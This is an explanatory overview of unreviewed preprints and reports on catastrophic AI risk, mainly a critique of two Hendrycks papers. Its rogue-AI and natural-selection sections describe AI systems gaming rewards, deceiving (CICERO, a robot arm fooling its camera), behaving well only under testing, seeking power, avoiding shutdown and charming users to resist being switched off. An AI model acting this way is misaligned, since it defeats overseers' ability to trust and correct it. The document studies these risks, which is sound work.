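# Influential overviews of catastrophic AI risk that circulated as preprints and reports

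## Peer review, preprints and reports in AI research

Since the mid-2010s, researchers have written a series of long texts on how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Newcomers to the field often start with them, other researchers cite them, and officials have drawn on some of them. Researchers posted several of the best known on a public server or a website, and most people read versions that had not passed peer review. The lack of peer review does not settle whether a text is right, and how much it matters depends on what reviewers would have checked and what other checking took place.

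A catastrophic risk is a risk of devastating harm to very large numbers of people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a disaster from which humanity could not recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. A permanent world dictatorship might kill fewer people and still count as existential, because humanity could never recover from it. An argument that AI might do enormous damage may therefore give little support to the claim that it poses an existential risk.

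### How conferences and journals review a paper

In peer review, independent experts assess a manuscript, and a journal or conference uses their advice to decide whether to accept it. Most sciences rely mainly on journals for this, but in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, the big yearly conferences matter more, especially NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

Before submitting to NeurIPS, authors must remove their names from the manuscript and keep the main text to nine pages, not counting references and appendices. The organisers can reject a paper that breaks these rules without sending it to reviewers (a "desk rejection"). Reviewers, who are researchers and often have papers of their own in the same round, look through the submissions and bid for the ones they feel able to judge. The organisers then assign each paper to reviewers who have no conflict of interest.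 At NeurIPS, this rules out the authors' relatives, doctoral supervisors and recent co-authors.

Reviewers then had about three weeks to read their papers under ICLR's 2026 timetable, while NeurIPS allowed about four. ICLR asks each reviewer what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the existing literature, whether the paper supports its claims, and whether it adds knowledge of value to the field. Papers at ICLR 2025 received about four reviews each on average. Good reviews can check individual lines of algebra. In one sample that ICLR offers as a model, the reviewer asks how a square disappears between two lines of a proof. In another, the reviewer recommends rejection partly because most of the results are not statistically significant.

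The authors then see the reviews and answer them. At ICLR they may also upload a revised paper during the discussion, and reviewers can raise or lower their recommendations. ICML limits the exchange to a reply from the authors, a follow-up from the reviewer and a final reply from the authors, each within 5,000 characters. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs all of this and recommends acceptance or rejection. The area chairs' judgment largely determines which papers are accepted, according to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026). ICLR's timetable allowed about eleven weeks from the submission deadline to the reviewers' final recommendations.

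Journals work on the same principle but without a shared calendar, so authors submit when they are ready. An editor decides whether the paper deserves review and, if so, sends it to a few referees. Their reports lead to rejection, acceptance or, very often, a request for changes, after which the referees may read the paper again. This can take more than a year, though journals tend to allow longer papers. The main machine learning journals accept papers on a rolling schedule, as NeurIPS (2026) explained when it invited authors from three journals to present their work at the conference.

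Peer review does not guarantee that a paper is correct. ICLR had more than 19,000 papers to review for 2026, and it warned reviewers that it might reject their own submissions if they handed in placeholder reviews and failed to improve them. But a reviewed paper has been read by a few outsiders whose job was to find fault, and whose objections could have led to its rejection.

### Preprints, reports and what arXiv checks

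A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review, or without it. According to Scientific American, physicists mailed paper copies of unreviewed manuscripts to laboratory libraries around the world before the server arXiv replaced this practice in 1991. Computer scientists now routinely post preprints, often while a conference is still reviewing the same paper. The NeurIPS paper template includes a preprint setting, and ICLR advises reviewers who come across the arXiv version of a submission to ignore it.

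A preprint can become very influential. *Preprinting in AI Ethics*, an article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, gives the example of a 2023 preprint in which Microsoft researchers saw "sparks" of general intelligence in OpenAI's model GPT-4. By January 2024, the preprint had 1,183 citations.

Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees screen each arXiv submission before it goes public. They check that it has the form of a scholarly paper, is in the right subject category and is of interest to the field. They can decline a paper that lacks originality or significance, or that contains plagiarism or falsified content. Since 2025, arXiv's computer science section has also used outside peer review to filter review articles and position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, according to The Decoder. But moderators do not send papers to referees,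 give authors feedback or have to check the argument step by step, so an original, on-topic paper in scholarly form can get through even if it rests on a false premise. ICLR accordingly does not count arXiv as a peer-reviewed venue, and it may excuse authors for not knowing about papers that exist only there.

A report is a text that its authors or their organisation publish themselves, with or without outside comments. Research institutes and think tanks routinely publish this way. A report can be hard to distinguish from a preprint, because authors can also post reports on arXiv. "Unreviewed text" covers both, provided the version that circulated had not passed peer review.

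Some authors and funders commission reviews as a substitute for peer review, asking named experts for written criticism that they may then publish. These experts can write at greater length than conference reviewers, who have many papers to review by a deadline, and if the reviews are published, readers can see who made each objection. However, the reviewers cannot block publication, and they are chosen by whoever commissions the review.

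### Four histories behind "not peer reviewed"

The phrase "not peer reviewed" can describe texts with quite different pasts.

- **Never submitted.** The authors did not send the text to any journal or conference.
- **Submitted and rejected.** Reviewers or editors turned the text down, and the authors released it anyway or left the existing preprint up.
- **Published later in another form.** A journal or book publisher brought out a shortened or rewritten version after review, while many readers went on using the first one.
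- **Checked by commissioned review.** Named experts criticised the text in writing, outside any journal or conference.

These can overlap. A conference may reject a paper that its authors then rewrite for a journal, and a text with commissioned reviews may also have gone to a journal. Some cases fit none of the four neatly. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* mentions the researcher Vuong, who with co-authors disagreed with reviewers and editors and posted a preprint instead of making the changes they wanted. That paper had been reviewed, but it came out without the reviewers' approval.

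There is usually little evidence that a text was never submitted for review, apart from its authors' word. ICLR posts submissions and their reviews online, including those of rejected papers, so a rejection there may leave a public record. Rejections elsewhere usually don't. NeurIPS requires its reviewers and chairs to keep submissions confidential and lets authors withdraw at any point, so a paper can be reviewed and withdrawn without outsiders knowing.

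Later publication is easier to establish, because a journal or publisher will have a page for the reviewed version. A DOI, the permanent identifier that journals attach to articles, is not enough by itself, since arXiv issues DOIs for preprints too. Someone then has to compare the preprint with the published version, because the reviewers approved only the text they read. Commissioned reviews are the simplest to confirm if their authors or funders publish them.

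An arXiv page may mention no journal because the authors never submitted the paper, because conferences rejected it, or because a journal accepted it and the authors never updated the page. In such a case, one can say only that the public record shows no reviewed version, not whether the authors sought review.

### Which texts, and why

Each text discussed below is mainly about catastrophic risk and circulated in a version that had not passed peer review. In addition, either researchers cite it widely or there is documentary evidence that policymakers used it. Peer-review status needs to be checked separately for each text.

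Seven texts qualify. Dan Hendrycks wrote *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) and, with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is the main example of a text with published reviews. ARCHES (2020) and TASRA (2023) survey ways AI could harm whole societies. *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025) are self-published forecasts.

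The seven texts were chosen for their influence, so they all had readers and critics. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* notes that the vast majority of preprints probably get no meaningful vetting from anyone. The seven cases are therefore a poor guide to how reliable unreviewed work is on average, but they can still show what happens when a prominent text goes without review, and how much of the missing criticism comes later from other sources.

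### Two precedents

Two earlier texts had already circulated widely in this way. They are background here because neither is mainly about catastrophe.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a machine learning system. They set out five research problems. Two arise from a wrong objective: a cleaning robot may cause side effects, such as knocking over a vase because that is quicker, or game its reward by covering a mess with something it cannot see through. A third arises when an objective is impractical to check often, so the robot has to learn from very little human feedback. The last two arise from learning itself: the robot may experiment with a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or habits from a factory floor may prove unsafe in an office. These examples come from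 Olah (2016), *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post in which Google announced the paper as a collaboration among scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The authors distinguished their work from that of "futurist" groups concerned with superintelligence, and chose problems that researchers could study by experiment on the systems of the day. They posted the 29-page paper to arXiv in June 2016 and revised it a month later, thanking nine people for detailed feedback. Google's publications page lists it as an arXiv preprint. The lack of a reviewed venue did little to limit its influence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) treats its scheme as commonly cited, and compares three of the five definitions with real cases to find what they miss.

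Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, turned from accidents to deliberate misuse by criminals, terrorists and states. Their central worry was that AI would disrupt the trade-off between the scale and quality of attacks. A swindler who can write one convincing letter or send a million crude ones might use AI to send a million convincing ones. The report traced this problem through digital, physical and political security, from automated hacking to weaponised drones and cheap fake video, and urged policymakers and technical researchers to prepare together. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 26 authors from 14 institutions, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for a New American Security.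 The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and came out a year later on arXiv and its own website, which the University of Cambridge advertised in *Global AI experts sound the alarm*. Its publication status is less clear than that of the 2016 paper. The Centre for the Governance of AI lists it as a "Joint Report". The Cambridge centre's page calls it a "peer-reviewed paper" but names no journal or conference, and the university's repository also labels *The malicious use of artificial intelligence* "Peer-reviewed". The label may reflect the consultation described in an appendix, in which Brundage and colleagues sent a draft to everyone who had attended the workshop and to additional experts. That is more outside reading than many preprints get, but the appendix describes no editor or referee who could reject the draft. On this evidence, the text is a report with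 expert consultation, and the "peer-reviewed" label remains unconfirmed.

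## "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023)

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* is a survey that restates arguments from many specialist papers for a wide audience. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside all worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco. The paper cites 147 sources, and for each kind of risk it explains how the harm could come about, includes at least one fictional story, proposes remedies, and sketches a world in which those remedies have worked.

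Few of the paper's arguments were new. Hendrycks also posted its introduction under the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. He added a page-by-page key giving the specialist terms for ideas that the paper explains in plain words. One is the "unilateralist's curse", which means that if any one of many groups can release something dangerous, the least cautious group decides for everyone.

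Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside sort risks by cause. Malicious use has an intentional cause, because someone wants to do harm. An AI race has an "environmental" cause, meaning that competition pushes people into choices they would rather avoid. Organizational risks have an accidental cause, because complicated systems fail and the people running them make mistakes. Rogue AIs have an internal cause, which is the AI system's own goals. The three cite a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for these labels.

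### Malicious use

AI could give dangerous skills to people who lack them today. The paper's main example is biological weapons, because a pathogen spreads by itself and a single attack could reach the whole world before anyone had a defence. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and it quickly proposed thousands. They reason that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people able to cause one, so AI assistants would multiply the risk by giving more people that ability. They give no source for this proportionality, which holds only if the newcomers are as likely to attack, and to succeed, as the people who already have the skills.

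Someone could also release an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to pursue a goal, and give it a destructive goal. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project called ChaosGPT instructed such an agent to "destroy humanity". The agent gathered material on nuclear weapons, posted some tweets and got no further. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the episode as a warning about what a more capable agent might do with the same instructions.

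Governments and companies can misuse AI too. Surveillance, personalised propaganda and autonomous weapons could let a small group control a population without millions of willing officials. Dictatorships have often fallen when the dictator died, but AI could keep a regime in power after that. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside count a permanent regime of this kind as an existential catastrophe.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" recommends keeping AI from terrorists through strict controls on models with biological capabilities, access through monitored cloud services, and proof of minimal risk before a developer releases a model openly. It would also make developers legally liable for harm. But restricting AI to a trusted few makes it easier for them to seize power. The paper acknowledges this problem and calls for democratic control and no more surveillance than necessary. It does not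 work out how to balance the risk of misuse against the risk of concentrated power, which is the hardest part of the proposal.

### AI race

The argument about races rests on a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each party leave everyone worse off. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. They imagine military leaders who think that more autonomous weapons carry a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, while holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Such leaders might accept the 10 percent risk, even if it were a risk of human extinction. If two rivals each ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19 percent.

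Autonomous weapons could make wars easier to start, because leaders would not have to risk their own soldiers' lives. AI could help attackers hide the origin of a cyberattack, which could lead the victim to retaliate against the wrong country. As combat speeds up, people have less time to make decisions and militaries have more reason to automate them.

Companies face similar pressure from their competitors. Ford designed the Pinto in a hurried 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed an updated airliner to market to compete with Airbus, and 346 people died in two crashes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside infer from such cases that AI developers will also cut corners. They also expect firms to replace workers with AI because their competitors do, until people no longer have the skills to run their own civilisation. This "enfeeblement", as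 they call it, could happen without any violence or any AI system turning against its owners. The paper then describes the whole process as natural selection among AIs, an argument taken from Hendrycks's other 2023 paper.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside propose remedies including safety regulation, international agreements with verification, and a requirement that a human make every decision to launch nuclear weapons. They also suggest that general-purpose AI may eventually need direct public control, perhaps through an international project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

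### Organizational risks

Accidents can happen even without malice or competitive pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex systems because nobody can foresee every interaction between the parts. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, a maintenance tag covered the indicator lights for a valve, so operators did not notice that the valve was closed.

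The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, even though the space race had largely faded. Chernobyl's reactor exploded the same year, after an ill-prepared night shift mishandled a safety test. The authors argue that AI developers should expect accidents too, because engineers understood reactors and rockets far better than anyone understands modern AI. This is a good argument that accidents will happen, but it gives little indication of how large they will be. Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe but did not threaten humanity. For an AI accident to be worse, something must spread the damage further. The authors' main candidate is copying, since a leaked model can spread until no one can recall it.

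The paper's example from AI itself is a small but real accident. While tidying up code, OpenAI researchers reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a language model. Overnight, the model learned to produce sexually explicit and hateful text, and nobody stopped the training before the run ended.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside recommend outside "red teams" that try to find dangers before release, staged releases, a chief risk officer, an internal audit team that reports to the board, and much stronger information security. They suggest that at least 30 percent of a company's research scientists should work on safety. They also warn that work presented as safety research often makes models more capable, so developers should measure whether safety improves relative to capability.

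Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside write that the US Air Force once set the codes for unlocking its nuclear missiles to eight zeros, as a former launch officer had disclosed. The article they cite is titled "Air Force Swears: Our Nuke Launch Code Was Never '00000000'", but they don't mention the Air Force's denial. The disclosure may still be true, and little in their argument depends on the anecdote, but a careful referee might have caught this kind of mistake.

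### Rogue AIs

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside use "rogue AI" to mean a system that pursues goals against human interests. They discuss proxy gaming, goal drift, power-seeking and deception, and describe these mechanisms as more speculative than the other three sources of risk.

Proxy gaming is close to what Amodei and colleagues had called gaming a reward. Developers can't measure exactly what they want, so they train a system on a proxy, and the system finds a way to score well without doing what they wanted. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. The agent found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. In a more serious case, American hospitals used software that treated patients' past healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Less money had been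 spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software flagged fewer than half as many black patients for extra care as it should have.

The claimed catastrophe is that a far more capable agent, with far more power to act, could pursue a flawed objective without regard for human life. The existing cases establish the mechanism but not this outcome. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), research on badly specified objectives can likewise establish particular failures but not, by itself, a probability of extinction.

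In goal drift, an AI system starts with acceptable goals and later acquires others. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that this could happen through intrinsification, in which something useful as a means becomes an end in itself. People first want money for what it buys, and some come to want it for its own sake. Similarly, a system trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, might come to seek conditions that had often accompanied reward. This requires the system, or its successors, to keep learning after the initial training. The evidence comes mostly from human psychology and from societies whose values changed for the worse, such as Germany in the 1930s. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the most speculative part of the paper.

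Power-seeking means gaining resources or influence because they help with many different goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee. The paper cites agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek as evidence that AI systems adopt useful intermediate aims. The hiders learned to build shelters from movable objects, though they were rewarded only for staying hidden. The experiment supports only the general idea, since building a shelter in a game is very different from resisting human control. The paper takes much of this discussion from Joseph Carlsmith and calls its premises "plausible but not certain".

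Deception would make the other problems harder to notice. Meta's program CICERO, built to play the board game Diplomacy, misled other players about its plans. A robot arm trained to grasp a ball learned to place its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to succeed. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside fear a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well under testing because it recognises the test, then pursues its own goals once people trust or depend on it. Neither example shows a system hiding a long-term goal, which the treacherous turn requires. CICERO played a game that rewards betrayal, and the robot arm could have learned its behaviour without any concept of deceiving people.

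To address these problems, "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" recommends against using AI to pursue open-ended goals or in critical infrastructure until developers can show that those uses are safe. It calls for research on detecting hidden behaviour in models and on making their outputs accurately reflect their internal representations. It also proposes an international "off-switch" that would let the United States, China and other countries quickly shut down AI systems in an emergency.

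### One of the stories, step by step

The paper's story about automated warfare ends with two countries destroying each other after a false alarm. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside present it as an illustration and do not identify which steps are supported by evidence.

| Step in the story | What the paper offers for it | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems make better military decisions than officers, so officers rely on them more | In 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights | Cited evidence, though about flying one aircraft |
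| A new weapon leaves less time to respond to an attack | General reasoning about the pace of war | Conjecture |
| Each side lets AI retaliate without human approval, because it doesn't trust the other to hold back | The Cold War arms race and the Cuban Missile Crisis; a 2014 leak about an American system for blocking cyberattacks automatically | Mostly historical analogy |
| One system reports an attack that isn't happening | In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist | Historical precedent |
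| Both sides' machines strike back before people can step in | In the 2010 Flash Crash, trading programs helped to wipe a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes | Cited evidence, but from finance |
| The war devastates both countries | None specific | Conjecture |

The best-supported step in the argument is that false alarms happen. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming missiles to be an error and did not pass it on. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" concludes that an AI system in his place could have started a nuclear war.

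The idea that militaries would let AI decide when to retaliate is much less well supported. The leaked American system was for blocking attacks on computer networks, and counterattacking was only a suggested future use. Rivals took enormous risks in the Cuban Missile Crisis, but people made the decisions. The paper opens with the story of Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet commander who talked a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo during the crisis. It claims that the torpedo would have been launched on any other Soviet submarine there that day, but it gives no source for the episode, and nobody can know what other crews would have done.

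A story of this kind can seem more likely than it is, because each step follows naturally from the one before. If each of the six steps had an 80 percent chance once the previous ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 26 percent. The overall risk could be higher, because other sequences could lead to the same war, so a reader can't judge that risk from one convincing story.

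### How likely are these catastrophes?

Hendrycks and colleagues consider what could go wrong, as risk managers do, but do not estimate the probability of a catastrophe, either overall or from any of the causes they discuss. They note that some of their scenarios are more likely than others and that some could not happen together.

At one point, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside name failure to coordinate and stop AI races as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. In an appendix answering common questions, they say developers should go slowly enough to make existential risk negligible, for example below 0.001 percent per century. This is one chance in 100,000, so even someone who finds most of the scenarios far-fetched might think the true risk is higher. Much of the case for slowing down therefore depends on accepting this standard. They defend it by pointing out that extinction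 is permanent, while slowing down would only delay the benefits of AI. A critic could reply that people who die of diseases that AI might have cured also lose something permanently, and they do not weigh this loss against the risk of extinction.

The paper is also a poor guide to priorities because it gives no probabilities. It recommends more than twenty measures, from documenting training data to building an international off-switch, but a government with money for only three would need another way to choose among them.

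### Do the four categories work?

The paper's four risk categories overlap a great deal. In its story about weak safety culture, executives overrule their chief risk officer, partly because competitors do even less about safety, and release a powerful model that terrorists use to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The paper files this story under organizational risks, but it also involves a race and malicious use. ChaosGPT could as easily have gone under rogue AIs. Challenger is an awkward example of an accident without competitive pressure, since the paper also describes NASA as putting its pace of launches ahead of safety.

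Hendrycks and colleagues describe the categories as places to intervene, without claiming that they are separate. Near the end of the paper, they trace some links between them. A race might lead a company to save money on information security, making it more likely that a model leaks to someone who wants to do harm. Or a company under pressure might mistake more capable models for safer ones and build something it can't control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue from these links for broad measures that also address present harms, such as disinformation and inequality, instead of technical work on AI control alone.

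Overlap between the categories matters little in a checklist of causes, but adding up probability estimates for each category would count the same disaster two or three times. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cites the paper for the point that catastrophe could happen in several ways, and adds that interactions between them do not justify a single equation for all AI risk.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, is more critical, though of the literature as a whole. Chin compares several surveys, including this one, and finds their choice of categories "fairly subjective". Some use three categories and others four, with different boundaries. Chin instead proposes describing each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI succeeds at something dangerous or fails at something useful, and whether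 one system or several are involved. Terrorists' use of a leaked model, for example, would not have to fit into a single category.

Chin also complains that writers on AI catastrophe rarely explain, step by step, how today's systems could come to cause one. The paper's stories partly do this, but they skip the difficult parts. In the bioterrorism story, for instance, an extremist group that has failed for years succeeds once it obtains an AI system. The authors say they kept the story vague to avoid giving anyone ideas. That is a sensible precaution, but it leaves readers unable to check the step on which the story depends.

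The overview omits some risks. Chin includes environmental risk, in the ecological sense, which the four categories don't cover. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds preventive war, in which a country attacks a rival to stop it from building an AI that would give it world dominance. The overview discusses AI as a cause of war at length but not this motive. It treats the welfare of AI systems mainly as a complication, because people who believe that AIs have rights might oppose switching them off.

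Such gaps are common. *The AI risk repository* (2024) compared many such classifications and found that they covered an average of 8 of its 24 kinds of risk. Only 3 percent included AI welfare and rights, and only 7 percent included risks from interactions between AI systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* covers these interactions in its discussions of automated war and goal drift.

Readers raised two further objections under *Risks from AI Overview Summary*, the Center for AI Safety's shortened version for an online forum. The first was to the evolutionary framing, on the grounds that AIs do not mutate. The second was that safety writers often say "AI" when they mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across all kinds of mental work. The second objection also applies to the full paper, which uses "AIs" both for the boat-racing program and for future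 systems more intelligent than any human. This makes it easy to overlook how far the paper extrapolates from its evidence. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside do not seem to have answered either objection. In the paper's appendix, they respond to objections they expected, such as the worry that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. They reply that society can work on both.

### The paper's expectations and later evidence

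By 2025, racing had become an openly stated aim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote a 2024 report in which a US congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The US government's 2025 AI plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. OpenAI argued that some rules, such as limits on the use of copyrighted material, would hurt the United States in its race with China. In 2024, OpenAI had disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman AI, reportedly without ever giving it the fifth of the company's computing power it had been promised.

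This evidence fits what Hendrycks and colleagues expected, but most of it concerns what people said. The broken promise comes closer to showing that safety work suffered, though it doesn't prove that competition was the reason. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also assume that racing makes AI less safe and cite the 2023 paper, among others, in support, so their article is not an independent test of that claim. They doubt that a race to AGI, in the strict sense of development driven mainly by the wish to get there first, had begun.

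Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also disagree with the paper about the incentives. In the paper's military example, racing is rational for each side, and only an agreement can save them both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is bad even for the likely winner, because the winner would face the same risk of losing control and might not gain lasting dominance. On their view, a country should race, if at all, only when it is certain that its rival will. If they are right, governments may be able to avoid a race by reassuring one another, and persuading leaders of the danger would help considerably. If the paper's example is closer to the truth, leaders could understand the danger and race anyway, and only enforceable agreements would help.

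The AI industry has moved towards the paper's view of uncontrolled agents. When the paper appeared, its main example of a rogue agent was ChaosGPT, which was closer to a stunt. Chin reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, counts advanced autonomous behaviour among the threats its members agree on, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The leading companies' safety frameworks generally include tests for dangerous capabilities. These tests show that the companies now take the possibility of rogue agents seriously, but they don't show how likely a disaster is.

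By September 2025, the warning about biological weapons had come true only in part, if at all. Chin wrote then that there were no credible claims of AI models suggesting previously unknown ways to develop such weapons, whereas in the paper's story an AI system designs a new virus. The paper also warns that AI would make existing expertise easier to use. Chin's observation does not count against that concern, which does not depend on AI producing anything new, and it applies only to the models of that time.

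### Versions and publication

The authors posted the first version to arXiv in June 2023 and the sixth that October. arXiv lists the paper under Computers and Society, with cross-listings in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning. The authors may have added some proposals during revision. The final version includes the international off-switch and legal liability for cloud companies that host rogue AIs, but *Risks from AI Overview Summary* mentions neither. The summary may have left them out, but anyone who quotes the paper's recommendations should check which version they come from.

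The acknowledgements in the final version list five people who helped with drafting and 22 others who gave feedback. They include philosophers and AI safety researchers, so a good number of informed people read the text before it was final, though none of them could have stopped its publication.

No journal or conference seems to have published the paper, although its material later went into a textbook. No public record shows whether the authors submitted it for review, so it counts as an unreviewed preprint.

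## "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (Hendrycks, 2023)

Hendrycks posted this paper in March 2023, three months before the overview he wrote with Mazeika and Woodside, which surveys many routes to catastrophe. In this paper he makes a single argument, that competition between companies and between armies will act on AI systems much as natural selection acts on living things, favouring systems that spread at people's expense.

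Hendrycks expects many AI agents to compete with one another. In his view, the danger doesn't require a developer to make a mistake or an AI to want power, only that people keep copying the systems that compete best. Many earlier arguments imagined one very powerful system with a goal its developers did not intend. In the best-known example, an AI built to make paperclips takes over the world to make more of them. Hendrycks thinks such stories rely too heavily on a flaw in training, and that an agent obsessed with paperclips would do badly against rivals without the obsession.

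### The premises and the conclusion

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. Therefore, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks adds that selfish agents more intelligent than people could take control of the future, much as people now decide whether tigers and gorillas survive.

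Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a sense borrowed from evolutionary biology. An agent is selfish if it behaves so as to spread its own information at others' expense, with or without intent. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. The fluke does this without intending to harm the ant. Hendrycks counts an AI as selfish when it takes over a task and leaves someone jobless, even if the AI has no concept of a person. A chatbot is also selfish in this sense if it charms its users so much that they object to switching it off.

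This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to establish but also less alarming. In an appendix, Hendrycks explains that selfish agents need not seek power, collude with others or even preserve themselves, since an agent may spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring or dying for its relatives. So a reader could accept that future AIs will be selfish and still ask why they would be dangerous. Only some of Hendrycks's examples would be catastrophic. They range from AI managers that lay off thousands of workers to AIs that hide their goals until they are strong enough to pursue them.

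Hendrycks also states the conclusion with varying confidence. He first argues that evolutionary forces "could" make influential AIs selfish, but by the end of the paper he writes that AIs "will likely be selfish". In lecture slides with the same title, Hendrycks (2024) claims that advanced AIs will be selfish because natural selection "will dominate", then says that this premise "may" be true. The difference matters because doubts about the argument's two premises compound, as do doubts about the steps in the overview's war story.

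Hendrycks also claims, as the paper's title indicates, that AIs will outcompete people. As in the overview, he expects competition to push companies into replacing workers with AI. He also argues that computer chips run at least a million times faster than neurons, so an AI could have the equivalent of 11 days to think for each second. But AIs could replace people in this way even if all the AIs were perfectly obedient. The claim about selfishness concerns which AIs spread at the expense of other AIs, so evidence of automation does little to support it.

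### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin proposed three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Hendrycks gives them as follows:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ in their traits.
- **Retention.** Later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread more than others.

These conditions don't mention genes, so they can apply outside biology. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Browsers differed from one another, and each version built on the last. Users abandoned Internet Explorer as more websites failed to work in it, while Chrome spread so successfully that Microsoft built Internet Explorer's successor on the same technology.

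Hendrycks expects AIs to vary because he expects there to be many of them. Armies, companies and private users want different things, and several agents can work in parallel. He calls it an "iron law" that a group of AI systems is more accurate than a single one. In his later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), he says only that this is "often" true. None of this variation requires random mutation, which answers the forum reader's objection to the overview.

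Retention is even easier to establish. Developers adapt old models, imitate their competitors, and reuse data and designs that worked. AIs might also imitate other AIs or help train their successors. Hendrycks requires only some similarity between one generation and the next, not exact copying.

AIs will differ in fitness because people will copy some more than others. An AI may spread because it is useful, or because it only appears useful, for example by telling users what they want to hear. It may also become so entangled in a company's operations that nobody can easily switch it off. Hendrycks also thinks an AI with more influence and resources would serve its owner better and so spread further.

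AI development almost certainly meets these conditions, but so do many harmless things, including car designs, which are one of Hendrycks's examples. He notes that regulations influence which designs succeed. Meeting the conditions shows only that some selection takes place. Hendrycks concludes that the remaining question is how intense it will be, which depends on how quickly AIs adapt, how much they vary and how fiercely their makers compete. But another question is whether selection will favour dangerous traits or safe ones.

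### The Price equation

Hendrycks supports the three conditions with the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. He does not write it out in the paper, although he does in the textbook. One common form is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

*Path probability selection in nature and path integral* gives the same equation with both sides multiplied by w̄. The symbols mean:

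- z is the value of the trait in one individual, and z̄ is its average across the population.
- Δz̄ is the change in that average between generations.
- w is an individual's fitness, meaning the number of descendants or copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.
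- Δz is the difference between an individual's trait and the average trait of its own copies.
- E means the average over the population, so E(wΔz) gives more weight to individuals that leave more copies.

The covariance term measures selection. *Price's equation made clear* explains that the other term measures transmission, meaning any systematic difference between parents and offspring.

Suppose there are 100 AI agents, of which 50 are cautious and 50 cut corners to get results. Let z be 0 for a cautious agent and 1 for a corner-cutter, so that the mean, z̄, is the share of corner-cutters, which starts at 50 percent. Companies copy each cautious agent once and each corner-cutter 1.5 times on average, then retire the originals. The new generation has 50 cautious agents and 75 corner-cutters, so z̄ has risen to 60 percent.

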